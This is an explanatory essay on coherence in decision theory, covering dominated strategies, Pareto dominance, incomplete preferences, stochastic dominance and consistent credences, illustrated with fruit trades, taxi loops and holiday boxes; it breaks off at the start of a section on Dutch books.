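# Coherence as undominated action: what it means for an agent not to undercut its own goals

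## What does it mean for an agent to undercut itself?

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose, coherence is a standard for judging an agent's actions by its own wants. An agent is anything that picks between options, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. It acts coherently if it never takes an option that gives it less of everything it wants than another option it could have taken. An agent that does take such an option undercuts itself. Whether an agent is coherent does not depend on whether its wants are good, so a thief can be coherent. Economists and philosophers have long used lapses of this kind in arguments about rational preference, and some writers on artificial intelligence have used those arguments to work out how very capable machines would behave.

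Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, gives an example in his introductory article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Alice, a fruit trader, has 8 apples and 1 orange, and would rather have more of each fruit than less. She makes three trades.

First she trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, which leaves her with no apples and 3 oranges. Four apples per orange may be a lot, but perhaps she is very fond of oranges. Next she trades 1 orange for 2 apples, which leaves her with 2 of each. Finally she trades another orange for 3 apples and ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had refused every trade, she would still have her 8 apples and 1 orange.

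Nobody needs to know how much Alice likes oranges to see that something went wrong. She has one orange either way, so the question of how many apples an orange is worth never comes up. As Yudkowsky points out, the verdict needs only that apples have some positive value to her. (Her loss is in apples alone, since she comes out level on oranges, and an exact definition has to say whether that is enough.)

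Yudkowsky compares Alice's result with not trading at all, but she had other courses open to her as well. Suppose the three offers come in the order above and she can take or leave each one. That gives seven possible endings:

| Trades Alice makes | Apples | Oranges | Ending that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | None |
| First only | 0 | 3 | None |
| Second only | 10 | 0 | Third only |
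| Third only | 11 | 0 | None |
| First and second | 2 | 2 | First and third |
| First and third | 3 | 2 | None |
| All three | 5 | 1 | None of the trades |

Coherence rules out three of the seven endings, because for each of them another ending has more apples and no fewer oranges. It doesn't determine which of the other four Alice should choose; that depends on her tastes. She can make the first trade and stop if she mostly wants oranges, or wait for the third if she mostly wants apples.

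The seven courses make up Alice's *feasible set*, the options she could have taken given her means and what she knew. Her means matter because she has to give up an orange in each of the second and third trades, and she starts with only one, so the table has no row for those two trades without the first. Her knowledge matters because the better option has to be one she could have picked without hindsight. If she had bought apples that turned out to be rotten inside, and nothing about them had given it away, she would merely have been unlucky.

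It is unclear which actions should count as feasible for an agent. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, because considering every possibility takes too much computation. For example, the rules allow a chess player to make the moves that lead to a win thirty moves deep, but she may have no way to find them in the time on her clock. If every physically possible action counts as feasible, hardly anyone is coherent, but if only the options the agent happened to think of count, hardly anyone is incoherent. A sensible standard between these extremes would count the options that a similar agent with similar experience could have found with a reasonable amount of thought, though this depends a fair amount on what "reasonable" means.

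Alice's wants are easy to state because they come in whole pieces of fruit, but most wants are harder to count. A *goal* is anything that the agent wants more of. An agent may have many goals, and some may be vague or concern when things happen. Someone building a career may want success and also enough leisure along the way to avoid burning out. Whether she gets that kind of leisure depends on how her free time is spread over the years. Thirty free evenings across the winter may be enough, while thirty free days after a collapse come too late, even if they add up to more time. So we may score a goal on an outcome, such as the fruit in Alice's basket at the end, or on a whole history of how things went. A person who goes home at six seems to throw money away for nothing unless we count the leisure she gets in exchange.

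### Taxi rides, pizza and the dominated strategy

The example that writers on this subject repeat most is older than the one about Alice, and Yudkowsky credits it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Suppose someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. If she takes a taxi each time she would rather be elsewhere, after three rides she will be back where she started, having spent hours traveling.

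Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of mathematics and AI safety, has the same joke with Oakland in place of Berkeley and money wasted instead of time. Both versions assume that the passenger wants to keep her time or money as well as be in the better city. Going round in a circle is a loss only if she does. A passenger who loved taxi rides for their own sake would have got something she wanted from the trip.

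Yudkowsky tells a version with pizza, in which a diner pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps and ends up with the mushroom slice again. He calls this a "dominated strategy", meaning that some other strategy does strictly better. Here, the diner would have done better to keep the first slice and the penny. The term comes from game theory, and it describes the whole plan rather than a single choice. Decision theorists also call such a plan a *policy*, a full set of instructions for what the agent does in each situation it may meet. The taxi passenger's policy is to ride from San Francisco to Berkeley, from Berkeley to San Jose, and from San Jose to San Francisco. Each instruction looks harmless on its own, but following all three takes the passenger back to the starting point.

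There are six ways to rank three cities from best to worst without ties, and any of them would keep her from riding in circles, so none of this settles where she ought to live. Arbital uses the name *coherence theorems* for results of this kind, in which an agent's behaviour or beliefs must look consistent in some stated way or else the agent suffers some stated penalty. Its definition of preference is deliberately minimal. An agent "locally prefers" one topping to another if it takes the first when offered both. This definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so it applies as easily to a program as to a person.

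By 2023 the idea had become a definition of coherence. In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer DragonGod describes coherent behaviour as "not executing strictly dominated strategies". A commenter on the essay says that as an agent grows more coherent, its drives tend to stop interfering with themselves and one another.

### An agent of one piece

DragonGod needed that gloss because the word also has a more demanding use. People often call someone coherent when her drives do not conflict, the things she wants fit together in a way she could explain, and her purposes stay the same from year to year. In the extreme version, which DragonGod calls "strong coherence", an agent's terminal goals (the ones it wants for their own sake) never change. DragonGod argues that many stories of AI catastrophe feature a machine like that.

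DragonGod denies that humans or other animals are like that. Mammals fear, play, make friends and love. These habits presumably spread because they helped the animals survive and breed, yet the animals seem to value them for their own sake and pursue whichever one the situation prompts. DragonGod labels the whole essay low-confidence speculation, and a list of things mammals care about is weak evidence about engineered systems. Even if the essay is right about animals, whether they undercut themselves depends on how they act on their many wants.

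A shopping example shows how the two senses differ. Ruth and Ben live on the same street. The corner shop sells what each of them needs for the week for £40. The market across town sells it for £35, but the return bus fare is £8. They each take the bus to the market and spend £43 in total.

Ben wants only to keep as much of his money as he can. He knew the fare, yet he is £3 worse off than he would have been at the corner shop, so he has undercut his only goal.

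Ruth would like to save money too, and to have her morning free, but she prefers the market's bread and has a friend who runs a stall there. These wants conflict, and she may resent the trip across town. The corner shop would save her money and time, but she would get worse bread and miss talking to her friend. Neither option is better on everything she cares about, so whichever she picks, she gives up one thing she wants to get another.

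Ben's trouble also turns up where the stakes are higher. Yudkowsky takes a hospital administrator, Robert, from a psychology experiment of 2000 on taboo trade-offs. Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or keep the money for the hospital's other needs, and most of the subjects got angry at him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky then supplies a list of other things that the hospital could buy, among them a dialysis machine at $100,000 that will save 3 lives and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that will save an expected 100. Say that Robert cares about nothing except the number of lives he saves. If the budget runs short and he buys the liver but leaves out the machine and the training, he has paid $1,000,000 for one life when $110,000 would have saved about 103. A Robert who shares the subjects' feeling, and so refuses to compare the items at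 all, risks exactly this result. (Yudkowsky made up Alice as a less distressing stand-in for a Robert who also weighs children against the old.)

Conflicting wants do make the mistake easier to commit. Imagine that Ruth sets off for the market, starts to resent the lost morning, turns back halfway and shops at the corner instead. She has spent £48 and much of her free time, and she has neither the bread nor the chat. Staying near home would have saved her money and time and been no worse in any other way. Acting on one want and then another left her worse off, which is the sort of thing the commenter on DragonGod's essay had in mind.

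Ruth needed to let one plan run to its end, not to have fewer wants. DragonGod quotes the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) making a similar point about an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Turner thinks a common measure of value is sometimes useful to such an agent because it keeps the agent from wasting resources that could have brought more dogs, more diamonds or both. This does not mean that the agent applies one measure to everything it does.

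### Scores and chances

The standard name for Turner's common measure is a *utility function*, a single numerical score for outcomes by which an agent can rank all its options. Yudkowsky scores an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A trader with those scores would have declined Alice's first offer of 2 oranges, worth 4, for 8 apples, worth 8. She would have been indifferent to the second offer and accepted the third, giving up an orange worth 2 for apples worth 3. She would have ended up with 11 apples.

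The numbers have no meaning beyond the choices they describe. Doubling all of them would not change the trader's behavior. Utility is not an extra good that she wants in addition to the fruit. Robert might never think about the price of a life, but an observer could still find a price that fits his choices.

The definition of coherence does not require an agent to put consistent numbers on what it cares about. Ruth, for example, passed the test without putting a number on her friend's company. Much of the literature nevertheless concludes that an agent that wastes nothing must have a utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs an argument that opens with the disputed claim that an agent does best to assign such numbers to whatever it cares about.

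So far every option has had a known result. Usually an agent is unsure what will follow from each option, so its choice also depends on its beliefs. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will happen.

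Yudkowsky offers his trader a bet in which she gives up 1 apple for a coin toss that gets her 1 orange on heads or 3 plums on tails. The apple is worth 1 to her, the orange 2, and the three plums together 1.5. The bet's expected utility is therefore half of 2 plus half of 1.5, or 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple. She doesn't need this calculation to decide here, because both outcomes are better than the apple and turning the bet down would leave her worse off however the coin landed.

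If the prize for tails is instead a single plum, worth 0.5, whether she should bet depends on her credence in heads. At a credence of 0.5, the bet has an expected utility of 1.25, and she should take it. If she suspects the coin is bent and her credence in heads is 0.25, the expected utility is 0.875, and she should keep her apple. If she thinks the coin is fair, takes the bet and gets the plum, she has lost half an apple's worth of fruit. But she has not undercut herself, because refusing the bet had a lower expected utility given what she believed when she chose.

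## When exactly is one option worse than another on every goal?

Alice lost three apples through her three trades and gained nothing. But she has one orange whether or not she trades, so the trades didn't leave her with less of everything she wants. If we read "less of everything" literally, we can't fault her for making them.

To be exact about this, write the agent's goals as functions u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. Each function gives every option a score, and a higher score means more of that goal. For Alice, u₁ counts apples and u₂ counts oranges. An option x can then beat an option y in two ways:

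- x *strictly dominates* y if uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every goal i.
- x *Pareto-dominates* y if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y) for every goal i, and uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for at least one of them.

An option is *undominated* in a given sense if no option in the feasible set dominates it in that sense. Pareto dominance is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who compared social arrangements by how each person fared in them. Here, options are compared by how well they serve each of a single agent's goals. Both definitions depend only on which of two scores is higher, not on the size of the gap, so it doesn't matter whether u₁ counts apples singly or by the dozen.

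Keeping 8 apples and 1 orange Pareto-dominates ending up with 5 apples and 1 orange, but doesn't strictly dominate it. None of Alice's seven possible endings strictly dominates any other, so a test for strict dominance would rule out none of them, including the three that coherence ruled out because they are Pareto-dominated.

The two tests agree if Alice can trade a little of one good for another. Suppose a neighbouring stall sells half oranges for 2 apples each. She could then have refused the three trades, bought one half orange, and gone home with 6 apples and 1½ oranges. This is more of both fruits than the 5 apples and 1 orange she actually has, so her result is now strictly dominated as well. The same reasoning works for any number of goals. If x beats y on one goal and ties with it on the rest, and the agent could give up a little of its surplus for a small gain on each of the tied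 goals, then a third option beats y on every goal.

Often no such exchange exists. Suppose a father wants to see his daughter's school play and to save money. The bus and the taxi would both get him there before the curtain goes up, and the taxi costs £20 more. He can't turn the £20 into seeing more of the play than all of it. The taxi is therefore not strictly dominated, although taking it throws £20 away. One goal on which all the feasible options tie is enough to make strict dominance impossible, however badly the agent does on its other goals. The Pareto test doesn't have this weakness, and it is the one that writers on coherence and AI usually have in mind: by a "dominated strategy" they mean one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. (DragonGod's phrase "strictly dominated strategies" is narrower if we take it literally.)

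### A set of utility functions

The Pareto test leaves many pairs of options unranked. For example, it doesn't rank Alice's 8 apples and 1 orange against the 11 apples she could have had by making only the third trade. The test uses only the fact that she likes both fruits, but she may know more about her tastes. Suppose she is sure that an orange is worth between 2 and 3½ apples to her, but can't narrow it down further. We can describe her with a family of utility functions, one for each exchange rate in that range, and say she prefers one basket to another if the first scores higher at every rate. A basket's score is linear in the exchange rate, so we only need to check the two ends of the range.

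| Trades Alice makes | Basket | Score with an orange at 2 | Score with an orange at 3½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 apples, 1 orange | 10 | 11.5 |
| Third only | 11 apples | 11 | 11 |
| First only | 3 oranges | 6 | 10.5 |
| First and third | 3 apples, 2 oranges | 7 | 10 |

All four endings passed the Pareto test when apples and oranges were separate goals. Now making no trades beats two of them, the 3 oranges and the mixed basket of 3 apples and 2 oranges. It neither beats nor loses to the 11 apples, because which is better depends on the rate.

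Alice isn't indifferent between those last two baskets, though. If she were, an extra half apple in either one would make her prefer it. But adding half an apple to the basket with the orange changes its scores to 10.5 and 12, against 11 and 11 for the other basket, so the comparison still depends on the rate. Decision theorists call this a *preferential gap*, where the agent prefers neither option and still prefers neither after a small improvement to one of them. An agent with at least one such gap has *incomplete preferences*.

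The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences quite generally. Their objects are lotteries, each of which gives every possible prize x some probability. They keep the standard conditions of expected utility theory except completeness, the condition that the agent has no gaps. Among the conditions they keep are transitivity (if p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r), independence (mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third doesn't change how they compare) and continuity (a ranking doesn't jump when the probabilities change by a hair). Under a technical condition that any finite list of prizes meets, there is then a set U of utility functions such that

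p is at least as good as q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery according to one function. An agent with complete preferences is the special case in which U needs only one function.

Because the theorem uses "at least as good as", preferring p to q outright means that every function in U scores p at least as high as q and at least one scores it higher. This is Pareto dominance with utility functions in place of goals. *Hard Choices Made Harder*, by the philosopher Ryan Doody, describes a family of views with a stricter reading, on which the agent prefers p only if every function scores it higher. The two readings differ when there are ties. If Alice's range ran from 2 to 3, the 11 apples would always score 11, and the basket with the orange would score between 10 and 11. She would prefer the 11 apples on the theorem's reading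 but not on the stricter one, because the baskets tie when an orange is worth exactly 3.

The functions in U need not be the agent's goals. In Alice's case, each function is a way of trading her goals off against each other. If she had no idea how to compare the fruits, U could consist of just two functions, one counting apples and one counting oranges, and the result would be the plain Pareto test. Adding the average of those two functions would change nothing, since any option that beats another on both counts also beats it on the average. Different sets can therefore represent the same preferences, so when Dubra and colleagues call the set unique, they mean unique in a defined sense that allows for such additions. Someone who knew all of Alice's preferences would know which trades she would accept, but might still be unable to say how many goals she has.

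### How the test weakens as goals multiply

The number of goals matters a great deal to how much the Pareto test can rule out. Take 100 options and give each one an independent random score on every goal. With one goal, a single option comes out best and dominates the other 99. With more goals, the average number of undominated options rises quickly:

| Number of goals | Undominated options out of 100, on average |
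|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |
| 10 | 93.8 |

We can get the figure for two goals by ranking the options from best to worst on the first goal. The option in place k beats everything behind it on that goal, so only the k − 1 options ahead of it can dominate it. It is undominated only if it beats all of them on the second goal, which means being the best of the first k there. Since the scores are random, the chance of that is 1/k. The average number of undominated options is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

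With a third goal, we again rank the options by the first goal. The option in place k is undominated if it is undominated among the first k options on the other two goals. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of those k options are undominated on those two goals, and each option is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance for the option in place k is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k. Adding these chances for k from 1 to 100 gives an average of 14.3 undominated options. Each further goal repeats this step, using the averages found for one fewer goal.

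With ten goals there is a shortcut. A given rival beats a given option on one goal with probability 1/2, and so on all ten with probability 1/1,024. There are 99 rivals, so the chance that at least one of them does it is no more than 99/1,024, or about 9.7%. At least 90 of the 100 options must therefore survive on average, and the step-by-step method puts the figure at nearly 94. (Ties have probability zero here, so strict and Pareto dominance give the same answers.)

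Computer scientists know this as a problem about the "maxima" of a set of vectors, where each vector lists an option's scores. In *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors* (*Journal of the ACM*, 1978), Bentley, Kung and colleagues studied how many maxima such a set has on average.

Real goals are seldom independent. Jobs with good pay may also tend to come with good colleagues, and goals that go together in this way leave fewer options undominated. Goals that conflict leave more. With only two goals, all 100 options are undominated if every gain on one goal comes with a loss on the other. So the table shows how little the test may rule out for an agent with ten unrelated goals, but not how many of a real person's options are undominated. Ties aside, adding a goal can make a dominated option undominated, but never the reverse.

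Whether one option is worse than another on every goal depends on how finely we divide the goals. Suppose a tenant wants a comfortable flat and a low rent, and gives each of two flats a score out of 10 for comfort and another for rent, with a higher rent score meaning a cheaper flat.

| | Quiet | Warmth | Comfort (average of the two) | Low rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canal Street | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
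| Mill Lane | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

If the tenant's goals are comfort and low rent, Mill Lane beats Canal Street on both, and moving to Canal Street would be a plain mistake. If her goals are quiet, warmth and low rent, the move is no longer a plain mistake, because Canal Street is warmer. The verdict changes only because her goals are listed differently, since the flats and her choice are the same in both cases.

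The right list depends on the tenant. When we score comfort as the average of quiet and warmth, we assume she would trade a point of one for a point of the other. If she always would, quiet and warmth belong together as one goal. If she has no settled rate of exchange at all, they are separate goals and Canal Street is undominated. If she has a rough rate, as Alice did with her oranges, neither list is quite right, and a set of utility functions describes her better.

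### When the result depends on chance

So far each option has led to a known result. When the result is uncertain, we can list the *states*, the ways the world might turn out that determine what each option would lead to, and define dominance in two ways. One option may be worse than another on every goal in every state. Or it may be worse on every goal in expectation, meaning that its average score on each goal, weighted by the agent's credences in the states, is lower.

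A gamble that is worse in every state is also worse in expectation, whatever the agent's credences, as long as the choice doesn't affect which state comes about. Studying, for example, affects whether a student passes, so she can expect to be better off studying even if, whether she passes or fails, she would be happier not having studied. A gamble can also be worse in expectation without being worse in every state. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, compare two gambles on a fair coin. The first pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the second pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first pays less on tails, but it pays $3 on average against the second's $2. For any sum, it also gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, a relation decision theorists call *stochastic dominance*.

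When only money is at stake, hardly anyone would take the worse gamble. The choice is harder when the outcomes serve different goals. In *Take the sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) considers someone who has no preference between A and B, and would still have none if either one were slightly better. He notes that this attitude may be turbulent, and that it would be natural to call it "tortured ambivalence". He asks what such a person should do when a coin toss decides which of the two she gets.

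In Doody's version, A is a skiing holiday in the Alps and B is a holiday at the beach. A coin toss that you don't see decides which holiday's voucher goes in a large box and which goes in a regular box. Someone then adds $20 to the large box, and you may take either one. Suppose you want adventure, rest and money, and that skiing scores 10 for adventure and 0 for rest, while the beach scores 0 for adventure and 10 for rest.

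| | Heads | Tails | Average adventure | Average rest | Average money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 | 5 | 5 | $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing | 5 | 5 | $0 |

The large box Pareto-dominates the regular one in expectation, since the two are equal on adventure and rest and the large box is better on money. But however the coin landed, you have no preference between the contents of the two boxes. The large box holds skiing with $20 and the regular box holds the beach if it landed heads, and the large box holds the beach with $20 and the regular box holds skiing if it landed tails. So you can be certain, before opening either box, that you don't prefer what is in the large box to what is in the regular one. Is it a mistake to take the regular box?

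Doody lays out the conflict as four principles that can't all be true if gaps like yours are possible:

- You should be indifferent between two gambles that give the same prizes with the same chances.
- You should prefer a gamble that does better in every state.
- If you prefer one thing to a second and are indifferent between the second and a third, you should prefer the first to the third.
- Nothing requires you to prefer a gamble when you know that, whatever the state, you won't prefer its outcome.

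Without the $20, the large box would offer the same prizes with the same chances as the regular box, so you should be indifferent between them. Adding the $20 makes the large box better however the coin landed. So you should prefer the large box with the $20 to the regular box. This conflicts with the last principle, under which you don't have to.

Philosophers disagree about which principle to give up. Doody counts Hare, whose own endorsement is cautious, among those who say you should take the $20, and Miriam Schoenfield among those who think either box is permissible. Schoenfield worries that a rule requiring you to take the large box would go beyond what we care about, which is getting things of value. Ralf Bader sides with Hare, and his article *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) defends stochastic dominance even when the agent can't compare some of the outcomes.

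One defence of the regular box is that you would not prefer the large box if you knew how the coin had landed, so you should not prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a case in which two gambles offer the same prize whichever way the coin lands, but one adds a small bonus on heads and the other adds it on tails. Once you know how the coin landed, you will certainly prefer one gamble to the other, but before you know, you should be indifferent between them. So what you know you will feel later is not always a guide to what you should feel now, and anyone who offers this defence needs a reason to think it is a guide in the case of the boxes.

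They also argue directly for the large box, using four gambles over three equally likely states. The outcomes are an apple, an orange and poison.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in which state brings the apple and which the poison. The poison is worse than the apple in every way, so they are easy to compare, and since the states are equally likely, you should be indifferent to the swap. Gamble 3 swaps the orange and the poison in gamble 2, and gamble 4 swaps the apple and the poison in gamble 3, so you should be indifferent to those changes too. By transitivity, you are then indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both gambles have the same outcome in state 3, so Francis and Gustafsson use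 the sure-thing principle to set that state aside. The only remaining difference is a swap of the apple and the orange, and you must be indifferent to that as well, even if you can't say how many apples an orange is worth. The same argument with holidays in place of fruit implies that the regular box is exactly as good as the large box without its $20.

Someone who wants to keep the regular box permissible can still reject the step about poison. Francis and Gustafsson admit that this step may look close to assuming their conclusion. They reply that it covers only outcomes the agent can easily compare, and that anyone who rejected it would have to give up nearly all reasoning about chances. Their reply seems right, and it makes the regular box hard to defend.

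The large box is better on only one goal and ties on the other two. Francis and Gustafsson also have a case in which one option is better in expectation on every goal. You can take a new job with a fixed package of $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation, or let a coin flip decide between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip gives you $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the fixed package is better on both. Yet you might not prefer the fixed package to either of the coin flip's possible outcomes, since one has more vacation and the other has more pay.

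Repeated tosses can leave you behind on both pay and vacation, though a single toss can't. If the employer tosses the coin every year for forty years, you fall behind the plain package on total pay if the long-vacation package comes up more than 16 times, and on total vacation if it comes up fewer than 24 times. You therefore fall behind on both if it comes up 17 to 23 times. The chance of that is about 73%, and it approaches certainty as the number of years grows. So an agent that takes many such gambles, each worse in expectation on every goal, will probably end up worse off on every goal. A single toss is worse on both goals only on average, so the case against it is weaker, though still good.

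For each goal, comparing options state by state requires only a ranking of the outcomes, but comparing their expected scores also requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are. This is why the job example assumes that each extra dollar and each extra day counts as much as the one before.

### Enough leisure, and safety first

Suppose instead that the new employee wants to sail round Britain each summer, which takes 50 days, and has no use for shorter breaks. Her leisure score is then 1 if she has at least 50 days of vacation and 0 otherwise. The plain package gives her 35 days, so it scores 0. The coin toss scores 0.5 on average because it gives her 55 days half the time. The plain package still has the better average pay, but the coin toss now has the better average leisure score, so the plain package no longer dominates it.

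Most people who want "enough" leisure are less absolute about it. A translator who needs 10 free hours a week would rather have 8 than 1. We can give her a score that rises with each hour up to 10 and then stays flat. Say that she can choose among these four contracts:

| Contract | Weekly pay | Free hours | Score that stays flat after 10 hours | All-or-nothing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | £600 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
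| Publisher | £700 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Agency | £750 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Law firm | £760 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If more leisure were always better, all four contracts would be undominated, since each step up in pay leaves her less free time. With the score that goes flat, the publisher Pareto-dominates the museum because she has enough leisure in both jobs and the publisher pays £100 more. With the all-or-nothing score, the law firm also dominates the agency, because the agency's 8 hours and the law firm's 1 hour both count as failure and the law firm pays £10 more. It is hard to believe that a real translator would see no difference between 8 free hours and 1, which is a reason to prefer the gentler score unless the agent has a use for the time, like the sailing trip, that really is all or nothing.

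A threshold can therefore make the Pareto test more demanding, because leisure above the threshold no longer counts in favour of an option that has less of something else. It makes the strict test less demanding. Once a contract gives the translator her 10 hours, no other contract can beat it on leisure, so none can strictly dominate it. She could turn down the publisher for a job with 10 free hours that paid £5 a week and still pass the strict test.

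Some agents put one goal absolutely ahead of another. Imagine a ferry captain who puts safety first and considers the timetable only when choosing between equally safe plans. Sailing through a storm would get the passengers in on time but at some extra risk, while waiting until morning would be safer but late. Neither plan Pareto-dominates the other, because each does better on one of his goals. But sailing is clearly the wrong choice by his own priorities. The list of goals leaves out their ranking, so to catch this mistake we have to compare the plans on safety first and look at the timetable only if they tie.

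A set of ordinary utility functions can't express such an order. If two plans are equally safe, the captain prefers one that is on time to one that is late. But he switches to the late plan if it becomes safer by one chance in a million, one in a billion, or any amount at all. Under each utility function, the late plan's expected utility changes continuously as this improvement shrinks to zero. So if every function scored the late plan at least as high as the on-time plan for every improvement, however small, every function would still do so at zero, and he would have no reason to prefer the on-time plan. The general condition, called mixture continuity, dates from 1953, and *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* makes it a requirement for any representation by real-valued functions of this kind.

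If safety had absolute priority, the timetable would also hardly ever affect the captain's choice, because two plans are almost never exactly equal in safety. He would accept any delay to remove one chance in a billion of an accident, and would probably never leave the harbour. A captain who says that safety comes first but still sails more likely gives safety a very large but finite weight, or wants the risk below a certain level and, once it is, wants to be on time.

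## How does coherent action differ from consistent belief?

The ferry captain can't weigh safety against the timetable without some idea of how likely a storm is, and his beliefs about that can be faulty too. Suppose his credence that a storm will come tonight is 0.6, and his credence that no storm will come is 0.7. Exactly one of these will happen, so his credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences like these "incoherent", and many philosophers still do. *Inconsistent* is a less confusing word for them, since the captain hasn't yet done anything that sets back his goals.

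Credences are consistent if they obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three:

- Every credence is between 0 and 1.
- A logical truth, such as "there will be a storm or there won't", has a credence of 1.
- If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

The captain's credence that there either will or won't be a storm should be 1.3 by the third axiom but 1 by the second.

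A further rule, *conditionalization*, covers learning. Suppose a commuter has a credence of 0.2 that it will snow overnight, and 0.15 that it will snow and her train will be late. If she wakes to snow and learns nothing else, her credence that the train will be late should become 0.15/0.2, or 0.75. In general, when she learns E, her new credence in X should be her old credence in "X and E" divided by her old credence in E.

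None of these rules is about goals. They also allow unreasonable beliefs. Someone can have a credence of 0.99 that the moon is made of cheese and still obey the axioms, as long as her credence that it isn't is 0.01.

### Attitudes that clash

Intentions and preferences can clash, just as beliefs can. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do it, but doesn't intend to get on her bike. Philosophers call the absence of such clashes *structural rationality*. We can spot a clash without knowing which attitude is at fault. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarchist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that he shouldn't keep both.

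Philosophers disagree about how much this kind of fit matters. John Broome thinks it is all there is to rationality, while Worsnip thinks responding well to one's reasons is a second and equally genuine kind of rationality. Niko Kolodny is more sceptical and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, rejects "requirements of formal coherence as such", including the requirement to have consistent beliefs. One defence of a view like his is that evidence never supports both a claim and its denial, so anyone who believes both already has a badly supported belief. On this argument, the inconsistency is not a further fault.

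Credences are a problem for this defence. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a case in which the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in some claim, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in its denial. If someone has a credence of 0.61 in the claim and 0.4 in its denial, the evidence permits each credence individually, but together they add up to 1.01 rather than 1.

Kolodny also asked what reason anyone has to be structurally rational. For actions the answer is easy, since an agent that undercuts itself gets less of what it wants. Conflicting attitudes may be harmful too. Kiesewetter has argued that people who hold on to intentions they won't carry out are prone to waste. The shopper, for example, might clear out her fridge for groceries she will never fetch, but this waste depends on what she goes on to do.

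### Good beliefs with bad choices, and the reverse

An agent can have consistent beliefs and still undercut its own goals. Nothing was wrong with Ben's beliefs when he took the bus to the market and wasted £3. The passenger who rides from city to city in a circle may also know to the minute how long each ride takes. Her preferences conflict, but her credences about the journeys need no correction, so she can't save time by revising them.

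The reverse, inconsistent belief without incoherent action, is at least as common. Suppose a retired teacher has a credence of 0.6 that a single poet composed the *Iliad* and 0.7 that no single poet did. He never writes about it, bets on it or faces a choice that depends on it. His credences are inconsistent, but there is no option he should have taken instead.

Inconsistent credences can be harmless even when a choice depends on them. Suppose sailing is worth 10 to the captain if the night is calm and 0 if there is a storm, while waiting is worth 6 either way. With his credences of 0.6 in a storm and 0.7 in a calm night, sailing scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and waiting scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.8, so he waits. Dividing both credences by 1.3 makes them consistent, at 0.46 and 0.54, and the scores become 5.4 and 6. Every score shrinks in the same proportion, so the same option still scores highest.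 As long as he works out every score in this way, he will choose exactly as a captain with consistent credences would.

The harm comes when an agent scores some options in this way and others directly. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of an agent who assigns a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Someone offers to trade her 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for 1 apple. She scores the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, compares this with the 1 apple she has, and accepts. She loses 0.2 apples whichever way the coin lands. If she had scored keeping her apple by the same method, she would have got 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3 apples and refused the trade.

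### How to sell a dollar for $1.30

The best-known argument connecting belief to action involves the same mistake. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose the bettor money whatever happens. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea briefly in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and de Finetti developed it in 1937. Both assumed that credences guide what a person will pay for a bet. In the simplest version, as the philosopher Alan Hájek explains, someone with a credence of ½ in heads values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents.

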